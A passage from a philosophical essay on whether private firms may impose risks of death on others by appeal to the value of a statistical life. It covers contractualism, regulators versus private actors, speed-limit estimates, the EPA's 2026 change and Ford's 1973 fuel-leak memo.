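Hansson's condition about acceptance is harder to defend. Hardly anyone can avoid using roads and electricity, so using them is weak evidence that a person agrees to the risks. Those who do avoid them, such as members of an Amish community, fall outside the principle, because Hansson limits it to people who don't seclude themselves from the practice. But they breathe the same air as everyone else, and the principle does not explain why others may endanger them. Hansson also admits that nobody can track every exchange of risks across a society, and suggests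 looking mainly at exchanges within one sector, such as transport or industrial production.

### Scanlon's test

Contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon introduced in 1982, offers a more general way of deciding when a risk is justifiable to the person who bears it. On this view, an act is wrong if some affected individual could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Waisman, following the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, explains the test in terms of complaints. It works as follows:

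1. State the competing principles, such as one that permits a kind of risky activity and one that forbids it.
2. For each principle, find the person who would have the strongest complaint if people generally accepted it.
3. Compare those complaints with each other, without adding together the complaints of different people.
4. Choose the principle whose strongest complaint is weakest. Nobody can reasonably reject it, because every alternative would burden someone more.

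In Scanlon's best-known example, a technician is trapped in a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. Each viewer would lose only a few minutes of entertainment, so the technician has the strongest complaint, however many viewers there are.

To apply the test to risk, a contractualist must decide what a person facing a risk can complain about. In the ex post form, the complaint is about the harm that actually happens. Zameska describes this form as counting the full value of an outcome regardless of how likely it was. The plant then fails the test, since a neighbour who dies loses far more than the owner would lose by keeping his old process. But driving for pleasure fails too, because some pedestrian will eventually die and no driver would lose nearly as much by staying at home.

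On the ex ante form, a person's complaint depends on their prospects before anyone knows the outcome, so a small chance of death gives them a much weaker complaint than death itself. Driving is easily permissible because nearly everyone benefits more from using the roads than they lose from the small risk that comes with it.

### Frick's defence of the ex ante form

In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends the ex ante form with a case about a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine will save all of them but leave each with a permanent limp. A second gives each child a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and otherwise leaves her unharmed. About 1,000 children will die if the government chooses the second vaccine, so the ex post form favours the first, since a death is much worse than a limp. But a parent who cared only about her own child might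 well choose the second. Frick thinks the government may choose it too, because it can tell every child that this vaccine offered her the better prospects.

Suppose a third vaccine will fully protect 999,000 of the children but is useless for the other 1,000, whom doctors can already identify by their genes. About as many children will die as with the second vaccine. But these 1,000 are certain to die if the government chooses this vaccine over the first, so their complaint is far stronger than a complaint about a limp. The ex ante form therefore permits the second vaccine but forbids the third, because the children who will die from the third can be identified in advance. Broome's sealed box raises the same difficulty, and Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, lists it among the objections to the ex ante form. He proposes that people's complaints should reflect both the harms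 that occur and the risks they have to live under.

Another objection is that the ex ante form seems to permit monstrous lotteries. Suppose doctors could save most of the million children only by choosing 1,000 at random and performing lethal experiments on them. Before the draw, the plan gives every child a 99.9 percent chance of survival instead of none. Frick replies that a plan carried out in stages must be justifiable to each person at every stage. Once the doctors have drawn the names, they cannot justify the experiments to the chosen children. The second vaccine meets this requirement because nobody ever has to act against a known child. The owner might meet it at first too, but he would have to reconsider if a medical test later showed that his fumes endangered only ten of the neighbours.

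Frick's requirement leaves some uncomfortable results. In one of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking inside a chemical factory, and the only available repairman has a 90 percent chance of dying if he goes in to stop it. Releasing the gas outside instead would give each of 10,000 people nearby a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The repairman has by far the strongest ex ante complaint, so the test favours releasing the gas, although this is expected to kill ten people instead of 0.9. Hansson thinks a rational person might refuse to sacrifice the repairman, but a contractualist has to refuse even if far more people outside are at risk. Frick avoids this by treating contractualism as only part of morality, in which overall well-being also counts and can sometimes outweigh what is fair to each person.

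*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante form also cannot explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. If a risk was justifiable to someone beforehand, it is unclear what she can complain about when the harm occurs. The problem is worse for fatal risks, because a person who thinks only of her own prospects has little reason to pay for a scheme that would compensate her after her death.

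### Whether contractualists end up adding people's losses together

A contractualist who compares individuals' complaints ex ante would have to permit the owner's plan, even though the owner defends it by adding up money and deaths. Forbidding the plan would cost him $12 million, while permitting it would cost each neighbour $100, so he has the stronger complaint. That would still be true if the plan earned him only $200. A test meant to protect individuals would then permit him to cause one expected death for $200.

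Contractualists can reply that the test applies to general principles, which other people will use as well. If 1,000 people each imposed a 1 in 100,000 risk on the same neighbour, she would face about a 1 in 100 chance of death. In the standard model used earlier, she would pay about $95,000 to remove that risk. A chance to make $200 by endangering others would hardly compensate her, so she could reject the principle.

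This reply adds up many small risks, which makes it vulnerable to an objection from the legal scholar Barbara Fried. She argued in 2012 that many of the principles contractualists offer in place of aggregation are aggregation under another name, and that the rest would bring ordinary life to a halt if applied to every activity that creates some risk. The ex post form has this second problem.

The charge of disguised aggregation is strongest when everyone has the same chance of gaining or losing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the economist John Harsanyi imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what position they would hold. If a fifth of the population would be migrant workers, each person would assume a 20 percent chance of being one. They would choose the society with the highest expected utility, which for a fixed population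 is also the one with the highest total. A contractualist who considers only these people's prospects will therefore agree with someone who adds up well-being.

But the plant's neighbours already know that they will bear the risk and that the owner will keep the money. The total of all the risks and benefits in one neighbour's life does not include the owner's $12 million, because she gets none of it. Fried's objection therefore suggests that contractualism adds little to the case for driving, where most people both bear the risk and benefit from it, but it doesn't show that a contractualist has to approve of the plant.

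### Waisman's fishers

Waisman applies these ideas to wastewater from power stations. He imagines subsistence fishers who eat contaminated shellfish and face a small risk of fatal heart disease. They are not customers of the firm that endangers them and have no other stake in it. He looks for a justification first in what the firm does for them, then in what its industry does for them, and finally in the rules of the whole economy.

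A firm can sometimes justify a risk by the service it provides to the people who bear it. Drinking water may contain traces of arsenic that give each customer about a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, but the water company still improves her prospects overall by giving her a reliable supply of clean water. The power company cannot justify its risk to the fishers this way, because it gives them nothing. It could argue that its customers, workers and shareholders gain more than the fishers lose, but Waisman thinks this sacrifices the fishers' interests to those of other people. He is more sympathetic if the activity directly saves many lives, as in his example of a vaccine factory that kills one person and saves 1,000.

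The vaccine case is less straightforward if we compare individuals' complaints. Suppose the factory exposes each neighbour to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, and its vaccine spares each of a million people a 1 in 1,000 risk. Each recipient then has a far stronger complaint against closing the factory than any neighbour has against keeping it open. If the vaccine instead goes to a billion people and still saves 1,000 lives, each recipient avoids only a 1 in 1,000,000 risk, so a neighbour has the stronger complaint. Waisman therefore has to rely on the total number of lives saved to justify the factory in every such case.

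In the power company's case, Waisman considers the industry as a whole. The fishers presumably use electricity from somewhere, and steam-driven stations provided about 70 percent of American generating capacity when the US Environmental Protection Agency studied them. In his example, electricity is worth $5,000 a year to a fisher, and generating it exposes her to a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death that she would pay $1,000 to avoid. She is therefore $4,000 better off with the electricity and the risk than without either. If the industry cannot remove the risk without shutting down, she would have a stronger complaint against a principle forbidding the risk than against one permitting it. Nobody can then reasonably reject the permissive principle, even if her complaint against it is the strongest anyone has.

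This argument must count the risks from all the power stations together. If five stations each exposed the fisher to a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death, the combined risk would be as bad for her as losing about $5,000, which would cancel the entire benefit she gets from electricity. Each firm could still truthfully say that this benefit was five times as large as the harm to her from its own station's risk. If a sixth station added the same risk, she would be better off without the industry.

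Some industries are less useful to the people they endanger. Waisman imagines a meat-processing plant that pollutes a river used by fishers who don't benefit from the meat industry. He suggests that the plant's operators might appeal to a principle covering the whole economy. If many firms impose risks on people who don't benefit from their industries, banning all such firms could cause so much disruption that the fishers would be worse off. He acknowledges that this depends on how common such firms are, which he doesn't try to establish.

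Even if such risks are common, the fishers could propose a narrower principle, perhaps one that forbids them only in industries society could easily do without, such as perfume or luxury goods. This would be much less disruptive. When he discusses electricity, Waisman himself argues for narrow principles on the grounds that it is easier to tell whom they burden and by how much. He would need to explain why the fishers must accept a broad one. His argument for the power station is therefore much stronger than his argument for the meat plant.

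### Permission to act and the precautions owed

Even if the fishers' use of electricity justifies having power stations, the stations may be more dangerous than they need to be. Waisman insists that permission to carry on an activity does not settle how much its operators must spend to make it safer.

The owner's old process shows that his plant can run without the new risk. So even if his neighbours benefit from the industry, and would have no good objection to a risk it couldn't avoid, those benefits don't justify the change. He has to justify the change by what it adds, which is only $12 million for him.

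Waisman tests the official method with a fuller version of his $12 million regulation. A power industry exposes 100,000 fishers to a 1 in 50,000 risk of death, and the regulation would halve this to 1 in 100,000. The industry would pass the cost on to 100,000 customers, at $120 each. To keep the comparison simple, he assumes that the customers and the fishers are equally rich and would all pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk. As before, the regulation fails the official test by $2 million.

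In Waisman's view, rejecting it means imposing an extra 1 in 100,000 risk on the fishers so that other people can have cheaper electricity. The fishers benefit from electricity, but unless they are customers of the firms concerned, they may get nothing from the $12 million saving. He therefore thinks the constraint against imposing risks applies to the additional risk. A large enough gain in well-being could override the constraint, but he doubts that $2 million, or $10 per person, is enough in a decision affecting 200,000 people.

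Waisman accepts that cheaper electricity will help some of the fishers too, because they pay for it indirectly through their rent and the price of goods. But a contractualist has to justify the policy to every fisher, and Waisman thinks it unlikely that each would save enough to make up for the extra danger.

A contractualist could also compare each customer with each fisher. A customer would pay $120 to give a fisher something worth $100, so the customer has the stronger complaint and the regulation fails. Waisman accepts that this argument has some force, but points out that its result changes if a million customers share the same total cost, since each would pay only $12. The regulation still fails under the VSL, because the total cost is unchanged, but each fisher now has a stronger complaint than each customer.

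The two methods can disagree in either direction. Each regulation in this table prevents one expected death by removing a 1 in 100,000 risk from each of 100,000 fishers. The first two rows are Waisman's, and the other two extend his reasoning.

| Total cost | People paying | Cost to each payer | Value to each fisher | Required by the VSL? | Required by comparing individuals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
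| $12 million | 100,000 | $120 | $100 | No | No |
| $12 million | 1 million | $12 | $100 | No | Yes |
| $5 billion | 100 million | $50 | $100 | No | Yes |
| $2 million | 1 | $2 million | $100 | Yes | No |

Real regulations often spread their costs over many people. The Environmental Protection Agency expected its wastewater rule to raise the average household's electricity bill by $1.42 a year. At a 3 percent discount rate, it estimated the rule's annual cost at $479.5 million and gave a middle estimate of $463.0 million for the benefits. It adopted the rule anyway, because standards under the Clean Water Act don't depend on a strict comparison of costs and benefits. Waisman, who prefers a standard based on what an industry can feasibly afford, notes that the agency's analyses did not cover how much the fishers benefited from the power stations or paid for making them cleaner.

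### The welfarist reply

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis can start with a point from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. If people will pay at most $60 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk, making them pay more seems to leave them worse off. Waisman stipulates that the customers and fishers are alike, so spending $120 of a customer's money on a $100 benefit for a fisher appears to reduce overall well-being. Waisman replies that the loss of a life comes on top of the $100, but this reply is open to the same charge of double counting as Heinzerling's.

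Matthew Adler and Eric Posner offer a better defence against Waisman's complaint about distribution. Their position, which they call weak welfarism, is that overall well-being matters morally but doesn't decide every question, since rights and fair distribution may matter too. They recommend cost-benefit analysis as a rough but practical guide to overall well-being. On this view, an official could accept the calculation and still adopt the regulation because the fishers have a right to more protection.

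This defence undermines Waisman's conclusion that the VSL should play no part in regulating such risks, though it doesn't show that the official method reaches the right answer about the fishers. Waisman believes that a large enough gain in well-being can override the fishers' right, so he needs some way to measure the gain. In the example where the regulation costs $5 billion, looking only at the $50 each customer pays would miss the total cost. At $10 million per death prevented, the same money could save 500 lives elsewhere.

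The VSL may not be the best measure for this purpose. Adler now rejects the claim that the sums people would pay correctly measure their well-being, and instead defends cost-benefit analysis on the ground that the tax system can redistribute money. But some measure of the total cost is necessary unless one thinks its size never matters.

Welfarists could also say that Waisman is unfair to the customers, because he makes them pay $120 for a benefit that goes to others. Whether this is unfair depends, like the choice between willingness to pay and willingness to accept, on what the fishers were already entitled to. If they had a claim to the lower risk, the customers had been paying too little for electricity, because the price left out the risk to the fishers. Keating would support the fishers. In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, he argues that avoiding harm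 takes priority over providing benefits, and he bases this priority on people's autonomy. If he is right, a firm may owe the people it endangers more precaution than a cost-benefit analysis would justify.

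## Why a public regulator's position differs from a private actor's

Governments use the VSL to decide how much to spend on safety, whether to let others create risks, and sometimes whether to create risks themselves. The plant's owner claims that if an official may make these decisions by comparing money with expected deaths, so may he. But the official's reasons for doing so depend on her position, and they are much better for some of these decisions than for others.

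### Spending people's own money on their safety

If the 100,000 people in the programme case are also the taxpayers who would fund it, declining the programme saves each of them $120, and each gives up only safety that they value at $100. A regulator who declines it is doing what an agent would do when buying for a client. The owner is not acting as anyone's agent, and his neighbours receive none of the $12 million.

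According to Grüne-Yanoff (2009), in *Mismeasuring the value of statistical life*, such decisions rest on the principle that a government should change a risk of death if and only if the people who benefit are willing to bear the cost. He calls this vicarious regulation because officials act on citizens' valuations, not their own. Its defenders say it gives people more of what they want, respects their right to decide for themselves, and, like voting, lets everyone's preferences count.

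Grüne-Yanoff doubts that officials who rely on the VSL follow the principle. In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration used a value from the labour market to price the deaths that new trans fat labels would prevent. Accidents at work usually kill suddenly, whereas a bad diet kills through slow disease many years later, and people may pay different amounts to avoid each. He also quotes Heinzerling's complaint that the Environmental Protection Agency used the wages of dangerous jobs to value clean drinking water when it could have looked at what people pay for bottled water.

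He has a more technical objection to the wage studies. They usually record each worker in one job and fit a line through all the workers' wages and risks. The slope shows how pay differs between people in safer and riskier jobs, but every worker might want much more or much less than that for a change in her own risk. Kniesner and colleagues have since answered part of this objection by following the same men as they changed jobs.

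Citizens may reject a programme that is justified by their average willingness to pay, even if that average is measured perfectly. Suppose 60 percent of them would pay $40 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk and the other 40 percent would pay $190. The average is $100, so a programme that costs everyone $80 passes the official test, but 60 percent of voters would reject it in a referendum. Grüne-Yanoff points out that nobody has asked citizens to agree to this averaging. The people most exposed to a danger may also value safety differently from everyone else. For instance, high ozone levels mainly endanger the elderly, and younger people may not care much about ozone. He concludes that officials should measure the value of a statistical life (VSL) better and use it more narrowly, rather than abandon it.

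These objections weaken the authority's claim to act on its citizens' wishes, but they don't strengthen the owner's claim, because if the $10 million figure is a poor guide to what taxpayers want, it is no better a guide to what the neighbours want.

A ban on the plant's new process would cost the owner $12 million, so the authority is no longer spending the neighbours' money when it decides whether to impose one. Because allowing the process saves the neighbours nothing, the authority can't justify the risk by saying that it is sparing them an expense they don't want, and it needs some other reason to allow it.

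### Impartiality and the power to impose a loss

In a 1978 essay on ruthlessness in public life, the philosopher Thomas Nagel asked why governments may do things that would be wrong for a private person. A poor man who takes a rich man's money at gunpoint is a robber, but most people think a government acts legitimately when it takes the same money in tax, under threat of prison, and spends it on welfare payments. Nagel argued that the tax is different because a public institution imposes it impersonally, under rules meant to serve everybody. He thought such institutions may give more weight to overall results than individuals may, though there are still some limits on how they treat people. In return, the people who run them have to be more impartial, so an official, unlike a shopkeeper, may not give his brother a job.

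The owner claims a private person's freedom to seek his own profit and ignore the needs of strangers. When his profit requires endangering the neighbours, he also claims an official's power to impose a loss on some people because others will gain more. According to Nagel, only people who have given up the freedom to favour themselves have that power.

In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), Robert Goodin offered a different reason for treating officials as special. He thought utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, was a better guide for officials than for individuals. A private person usually knows a lot about the people her choices affect. An official writing a rule for a whole country knows mostly totals and averages, so she can hardly avoid basing her decision on them.

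Part of this reasoning also applies to the owner. He knows no more about each of his 100,000 neighbours than the authority does, so if adding up gains and losses is the right response to ignorance, he may do it too. But a utilitarian total counts everyone's well-being equally. Besides checking that $12 million is more than $10 million, he has to ask whether the $12 million would do more good for someone else, which it almost certainly would if he is already rich. An owner who used Goodin's argument to justify the risk would therefore have to give most of the profit away.

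An official's calculation also usually gets more outside checking than a private owner's. Suppose the owner's engineers put the risk at 1 in 100,000 when it is really 1 in 50,000. The neighbours' expected loss is then $20 million, and his plan fails even his own test. He gains from the mistake and has no reason to look for it. An official can make the same mistake, but she normally has to publish her estimates, answer objections and defend the decision in court if someone sues. Voters can also remove the politicians she works for.

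In practice, officials often fall short of this. Industries lobby them, while the 100,000 people living near a plant, or the people who eat fish from a polluted river, are a small minority in a national election. A regulator who listens only to the industry has a weak claim to decide for the neighbours, but her failure doesn't give the plant's owner the right to decide for them.

The difference depends on the relationship between whoever decides and the people at risk, and a public body can lack the right relationship too. If the neighbours owned the plant as a cooperative and voted to change its process and share the $12 million, all but those who voted against would be in much the same position as taxpayers declining a safety programme, even though the cooperative is private. If a state-owned power station poisoned a river to cut electricity bills in a distant capital, the fishers could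 make nearly the same complaint about the state as the plant's neighbours make about its owner.

### Whether a government can say that it merely let people die

The authority also had an excuse that the owner lacked, because it only allowed a death while he caused one. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005), the legal scholars Sunstein and Vermeule deny that governments can use this excuse.

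Sunstein and Vermeule take the death penalty as their example. One study available to them estimated that each execution in the United States deters about 18 murders. If that is right, a government that gives up executions allows about 18 preventable murders for each prisoner it spares. Many opponents of the death penalty would reply that the government kills the prisoners it executes, but merely fails to prevent the murders that executions would have deterred. Sunstein and Vermeule think this reply may work for individuals but fails for governments.

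Their main reason is that a government always has to choose some set of rules for other people, so it cannot stay out. In one of their examples, a homeowner sues a factory over air pollution. If the court rules against her, it has given the factory a right to pollute. They also imagine an absolute monarch who has defined homicide, set the limits of self-defence and fixed the punishments. When her subjects kill one another, she claims the same freedom as a private person not to get involved. The claim is absurd because her laws help determine how many of them die.

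Sunstein and Vermeule consider why people might treat harmful acts as worse than harmful omissions. People who injure others may show worse character than people who fail to help. A general duty to help would also greatly restrict people's freedom, and enforcing it might do more harm than good. None of these reasons applies well to a public official. For example, an official loses no personal freedom when citizens ask her to enforce the law against domestic violence.

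Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, accepts that governments have special duties but denies that this makes failing to deter a murder equivalent to carrying out an execution. An execution is a purposeful killing, and she argues that it is also an unjustified punishment. She also considers the deterrence studies highly suspect. *Killing in Good Conscience* makes the related objection that Sunstein and Vermeule's reasoning would justify other injustices by the state as well as executions.

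Steiker's point about purpose assumes that a government's intentions matter. David Enoch argued in 2007 that the difference between intending a harm and foreseeing it has no moral importance of its own when a state acts, even if it matters for individuals. This is plausible for much of what governments do. A mayor who knows that the town's water pipes will poison ten people can't defend leaving them in place by saying that she never wanted anyone to be poisoned. Even if Enoch is right, Steiker can still object to unjustified punishment, an objection that doesn't apply to decisions about pipes or power stations.

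For safety regulation, then, Sunstein and Vermeule have the stronger argument, at least when the government could easily prevent the harm. But their conclusion strengthens the case against the authority without weakening the case against the owner. Suppose again that a death someone causes counts double, as $20 million, and that a government must count the deaths it fails to prevent in the same way. The authority should then have bought the $12 million programme. A critic could instead count every death a government causes or fails to prevent as $10 million, and the authority could still decline the programme. Either way, the death that the owner causes still counts as $20 million, because Sunstein and Vermeule confine their argument to governments.

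The owner might answer that a large company resembles a government more than a person. A company can't have a vicious character, and a duty to protect people might burden it less than an individual. But if those points erase the distinction between causing deaths and failing to prevent them for companies, they make the deaths a company fails to prevent harder to excuse, without making the deaths it causes easier to excuse. The main reason for treating governments differently doesn't apply to the owner, because he hasn't written the rules his neighbours live under. He can also leave his process unchanged, whereas a government choosing between sets of laws has no equivalent option.

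Their example of the homeowner does change the authority's position, because it means that the authority does more than stand by when it lets the plant operate. It decides that the owner's wish to change his process outweighs the neighbours' wish to be safe. The neighbours can therefore blame the authority as well as the owner. The owner is still to blame, just as a dangerous driver is still to blame even if a careless licensing officer gave them a licence.

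### The price of a faster road

States also raise risks through their own decisions, and researchers have measured the price that American states accepted in one case. In 1974 Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour to save fuel. In 1987 it allowed states to raise the limit to 65 on rural interstate highways, and 40 did. The states controlled the limit, though they weren't driving the cars, and they had evidence that faster driving would kill more people.

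Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life*, used this change in the law to measure how much time drivers gained for each additional death. The law changed drivers' speeds for reasons unrelated to the weather. Simply comparing speeds with deaths would have been misleading, because drivers slow down in bad weather and at roadworks, which are dangerous anyway, so slow traffic can look as deadly as fast traffic.

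Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004) explain the design in a companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life*. They had complete data for 21 of the states that raised the limit and seven that kept it at 55 mph. Using data from 1982 to 1993, they compared rural interstates with urban interstates and rural main roads, neither of which the change covered. This let them account for anything that affected all of a state's roads in a given year, such as a harsh winter.

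Average speeds rose by only about 2.5 miles per hour, or 4 percent, which saves roughly four minutes on a journey of 100 miles. The death rate rose far more. In the working paper version, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002) put the increase at roughly 35 percent and the time saved at about 125,000 hours for each life lost. They valued an hour at the average wage in those states, which was $12.33 in 1997 dollars:

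125,000 hours × $12.33 = $1.54 million per death

The Daily Princetonian's *Professors calculate monetary statistical value of human life* (2002) puts the total at 45 million hours, which would correspond to about 360 deaths at the same rate.

Ashenfelter and Greenstone treat $1.54 million as an upper bound on the VSL, because a state that accepts one more death in return for $1.54 million of saved time must value preventing that death at no more than that amount. This assumes that legislators knew what the higher speed limit would do and voted as a typical driver would have wanted. Ashenfelter and Greenstone find both assumptions plausible, since the National Research Council had published a well-known report on the subject in 1984 and none of the states later reversed its decision. The lack of reversals is weak evidence, though, because every driver notices a quicker journey but hardly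 anyone can tell that a particular crash would not have happened at the old limit. The time saved per additional death, 125,000 hours, is about 14 years, while a driver who dies at 40 loses more than 30.

The estimate is also imprecise. Results for single states ranged from minus $1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, a spread that Ashenfelter and Greenstone think could be due to chance. The weighted average was $1.14 million for all 21 states and $2.31 million for the three with statistically significant results, so publishing only significant results would have about doubled the reported figure. They suspect that the same bias inflates other estimates of the VSL.

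Some evidence even suggests that the higher limit didn't increase deaths overall. According to Access Magazine, the death rate on all roads fell by 4.68 percent in 1987 in the states that raised the limit and hardly changed in the others. That could happen if the faster interstates drew traffic away from more dangerous roads. But the comparison doesn't account for other differences between the two groups of states, and the next year the death rate fell more in the states that kept the old limit.

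If Ashenfelter and Greenstone are right about the deaths, the states' higher speed limits failed the official cost-benefit test. Vox pointed out that the limits were a big net loss at the $7.4 million per death the Environmental Protection Agency was then using. The value governments put on a death in their manuals therefore differs from the value implied by their speed limits.

A company couldn't use the states' decisions to justify imposing a similar risk, whether or not those decisions were right. Suppose a haulage firm orders its drivers to exceed the speed limit by 10 miles per hour because this saves it $2 million in wages per expected death. It can't defend the order by saying that state legislatures accepted a smaller saving per death. When a state raised its limit, every driver could travel faster, most of the people who faced the extra danger also saved time, and voters could demand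 the old limit back. The firm's order endangers other motorists, who still have to drive at the legal speed, and the firm keeps the savings.

The higher limit left some people worse off, such as cautious drivers who kept driving at 55 among faster cars. But a state can offer these drivers a better justification than the firm can, because they use the same roads under the same rule as everyone else and have a vote on it.

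### Legal permission and moral permission

If the authority considers the owner's plan and decides not to forbid it, changing the process is legal. The owner may then conclude that officials have settled the moral question for him.

Officials leave many things alone for reasons unrelated to whether those things are right. They may lack the legal power to act, have worse dangers to deal with, or not know about the risk. A rule may also cost far more than voluntary action by the owner. Suppose a $1 million filter would remove the risk, but forcing the owner to fit it would require an inspection service costing another $11 million. The rule would cost $12 million to prevent one expected death, so the authority reasonably decides against it. The owner can prevent the same death for $1 million, so he ought to buy the filter even if he accepts the VSL as his guide.

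Sunstein and Vermeule similarly separate law from morality. American courts generally don't hold governments liable for failing to protect people from private violence, largely because judges are badly placed to enforce such a duty. Sunstein and Vermeule don't think this shields a government from moral criticism when its failure will predictably lead to many deaths. A firm can likewise have a legal right to do something morally wrong, and complying with a regulation doesn't always protect it from lawsuits.

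A regulator's permission sometimes makes a moral difference. People disagree about how much danger is acceptable and need a common rule. A driver who keeps to a limit of 65 mph has a good answer to someone who thinks 60 would be safer, because other drivers rely on the same limit and a legislature chose it. A common rule also matters when firms compete. If a plant owner alone pays for an expensive filter, he may lose business to rivals who don't, and the neighbours of their plants will be no safer. He could reasonably say he will accept any standard that applies to everyone.

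How far the owner can rely on the regulator depends on what officials decided. If they studied the new process, heard the neighbours' objections and judged the remaining risk acceptable, he has some reason to rely on their judgement. If they have never heard of the process, the absence of a rule is no evidence that the risk is acceptable. He also can't rely on a permit if he got it by hiding test results, or if he has since learned that the risk is ten times what officials believed, so that he would be causing ten expected deaths when they had approved one.

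If a permit carries moral weight, it is because of how officials reached their decision. It would carry the same weight if they had based the decision on what the industry could afford instead of the value of a statistical life (VSL). The owner can't gain that weight by doing the officials' calculation himself, because the neighbours had no chance to take part in it.

### When the regulator stops putting a price on deaths

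In January 2026, news organisations reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency would stop making this calculation for some of the most harmful forms of air pollution. Joselow (2026) wrote in the New York Times article *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* that the agency planned to count the cost of pollution limits to industry but not the monetary value of saving lives. An Associated Press report in Newsday quoted the agency as saying that it "will not be monetizing the impacts at this time."

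EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which accompanied new limits for gas turbines, largely confirms these reports. Officials write that they no longer put a monetary value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The headline about no longer considering lives saved slightly overstates this, since officials still describe the health effects in words and count the tons of pollution. They say the change will last until they have enough confidence in their models. The policy covers only those two pollutants, so it doesn't affect how the Department of Transportation values road deaths.

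Turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form both pollutants. The new rule tightens the limit for some turbines and loosens it for a class of large, efficient ones that don't run all the time. The table shows the agency's estimates, with money in 2024 dollars, discounted at 3 percent.

| Effect of the turbine rule | Agency's estimate |
|---|---|
| Added cost where limits tighten | $19.4 million |
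| Savings where the limit loosens | $53.2 million to $106.4 million |
| Nitrogen oxides in 2032 where limits tighten | 578 tons less |
| Nitrogen oxides in 2032 where the limit loosens | 282 to 563 tons more |
| Money value of deaths from fine particles and ozone | No estimate |

These are small quantities of pollution, and by 2032 the rule reduces the total slightly. But according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines*, the agency had proposed a stronger rule under President Biden that would have cut emissions significantly more. The agency's analysis includes industry's savings but no monetary value for the lives that the stronger rule might have protected.

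EPA officials defend the change by saying earlier analyses gave the public a false sense of precision. Analysts often multiplied tons of pollution by an average benefit per ton, even though the harm depends on the weather, local chemistry and how many people live nearby. The officials also consider the effects especially uncertain in places where the air already meets national standards.

Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, answer these points one by one. Hubbell used to lead the agency's work on estimating such benefits and is defending methods he helped develop, but the objections are good. He and Krupnick write that the agency had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and that expert panels have repeatedly found no safe threshold for fine particles. Costs are also uncertain, yet the agency still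 estimates them and gives that uncertainty only a few lines. If deaths have no dollar value, nobody can weigh them against costs, and Hubbell and Krupnick expect the resulting rules to be too weak.

Uncertainty about the number of deaths is a reason to give a wide range. HM Treasury warns that leaving deaths out treats safety as having no value. Leaving them out could matter far more for other rules. When the agency tightened the national standard for fine particles in 2024, it expected to prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and produce net health benefits of up to $46 billion in 2032. *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that the agency appears likely to overlook health effects again as it tries to roll back that standard.

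The change may well be lawful. Jeff Holmstead, a former senior air official at the agency who now works for the law firm Bracewell (2026), told Axios that neither the Clean Air Act nor any court decision requires the agency to put a money value on benefits. He expected no legal problems if officials explained their reasons and discussed the benefits. The law often bars the agency from basing a rule on a comparison of costs and benefits, so omitting the money values won't always change the rule.

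The change does create a problem for the view that the official price gives firms permission to impose risks. If a missing price counts as zero, a profit of one dollar is enough to justify the deaths that the plant's fumes would cause. If the owner uses the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million, his $12 million is too little. His neighbours face the same danger either way, and they haven't agreed to it. It is hard to believe that his right to endanger them depends on which agency's figure he uses. EPA officials don't suggest that it does. In the same analysis, they describe the health effects of turbine emissions as a cost that operators impose on other people and don't fully take into account.

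The change also weakens the moral justification a firm could once draw from the agency's permission. Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation* points out that cost-benefit figures help the public hold the government accountable. A firm that met the old limits could say that officials had compared the deaths with the cost of preventing them and had published their estimates for anyone to dispute. Where officials no longer make that comparison, the firm can say only that it is acting legally.

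## Companies that used a value of life in their own safety decisions

American car makers in the 1970s made calculations much like those of the imaginary plant owner. Engineers at Ford and General Motors compared the cost of preventing fires with a sum of money for each person the fires would kill. Most of the people at risk were the companies' own customers, who might at least pay less for a car that lacked a safety part. Juries still ruled against the companies, and some of the damages they awarded were among the largest in American history.

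### Ford's memo

In 1973 two Ford employees, E. F. Grush and C. S. Saunby, wrote an internal memo about fires from fuel leaks after crashes. The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), was considering a rule on fuel leaks in rollovers, and Ford wanted to know whether the rule would be worth its cost. The table gives the memo's figures, as printed in Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage Associated with the Static Rollover* (1977), with totals calculated.

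| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Vehicle fires prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost of the safer design | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | $137.5 million |

The safer design would have cost nearly three times as much as the harm it prevented was supposedly worth.

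The memo became notorious because of the Pinto, a small Ford whose fuel tank could burst in a rear-end collision. In the usual story, repeated in an EBSCO reference article, Ford worked out that paying for lawsuits would be cheaper than repairing the car. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz disputed this in a 1991 article, "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case". As the legal blog Overlawyered notes, he pointed out that the memo was about American cars in general. The 12.5 million vehicles included other manufacturers' cars, and the memo estimated what society would lose from the fires, not what Ford would pay in court. It also dealt with rollovers, while the Pinto's main problem was rear-end collisions.

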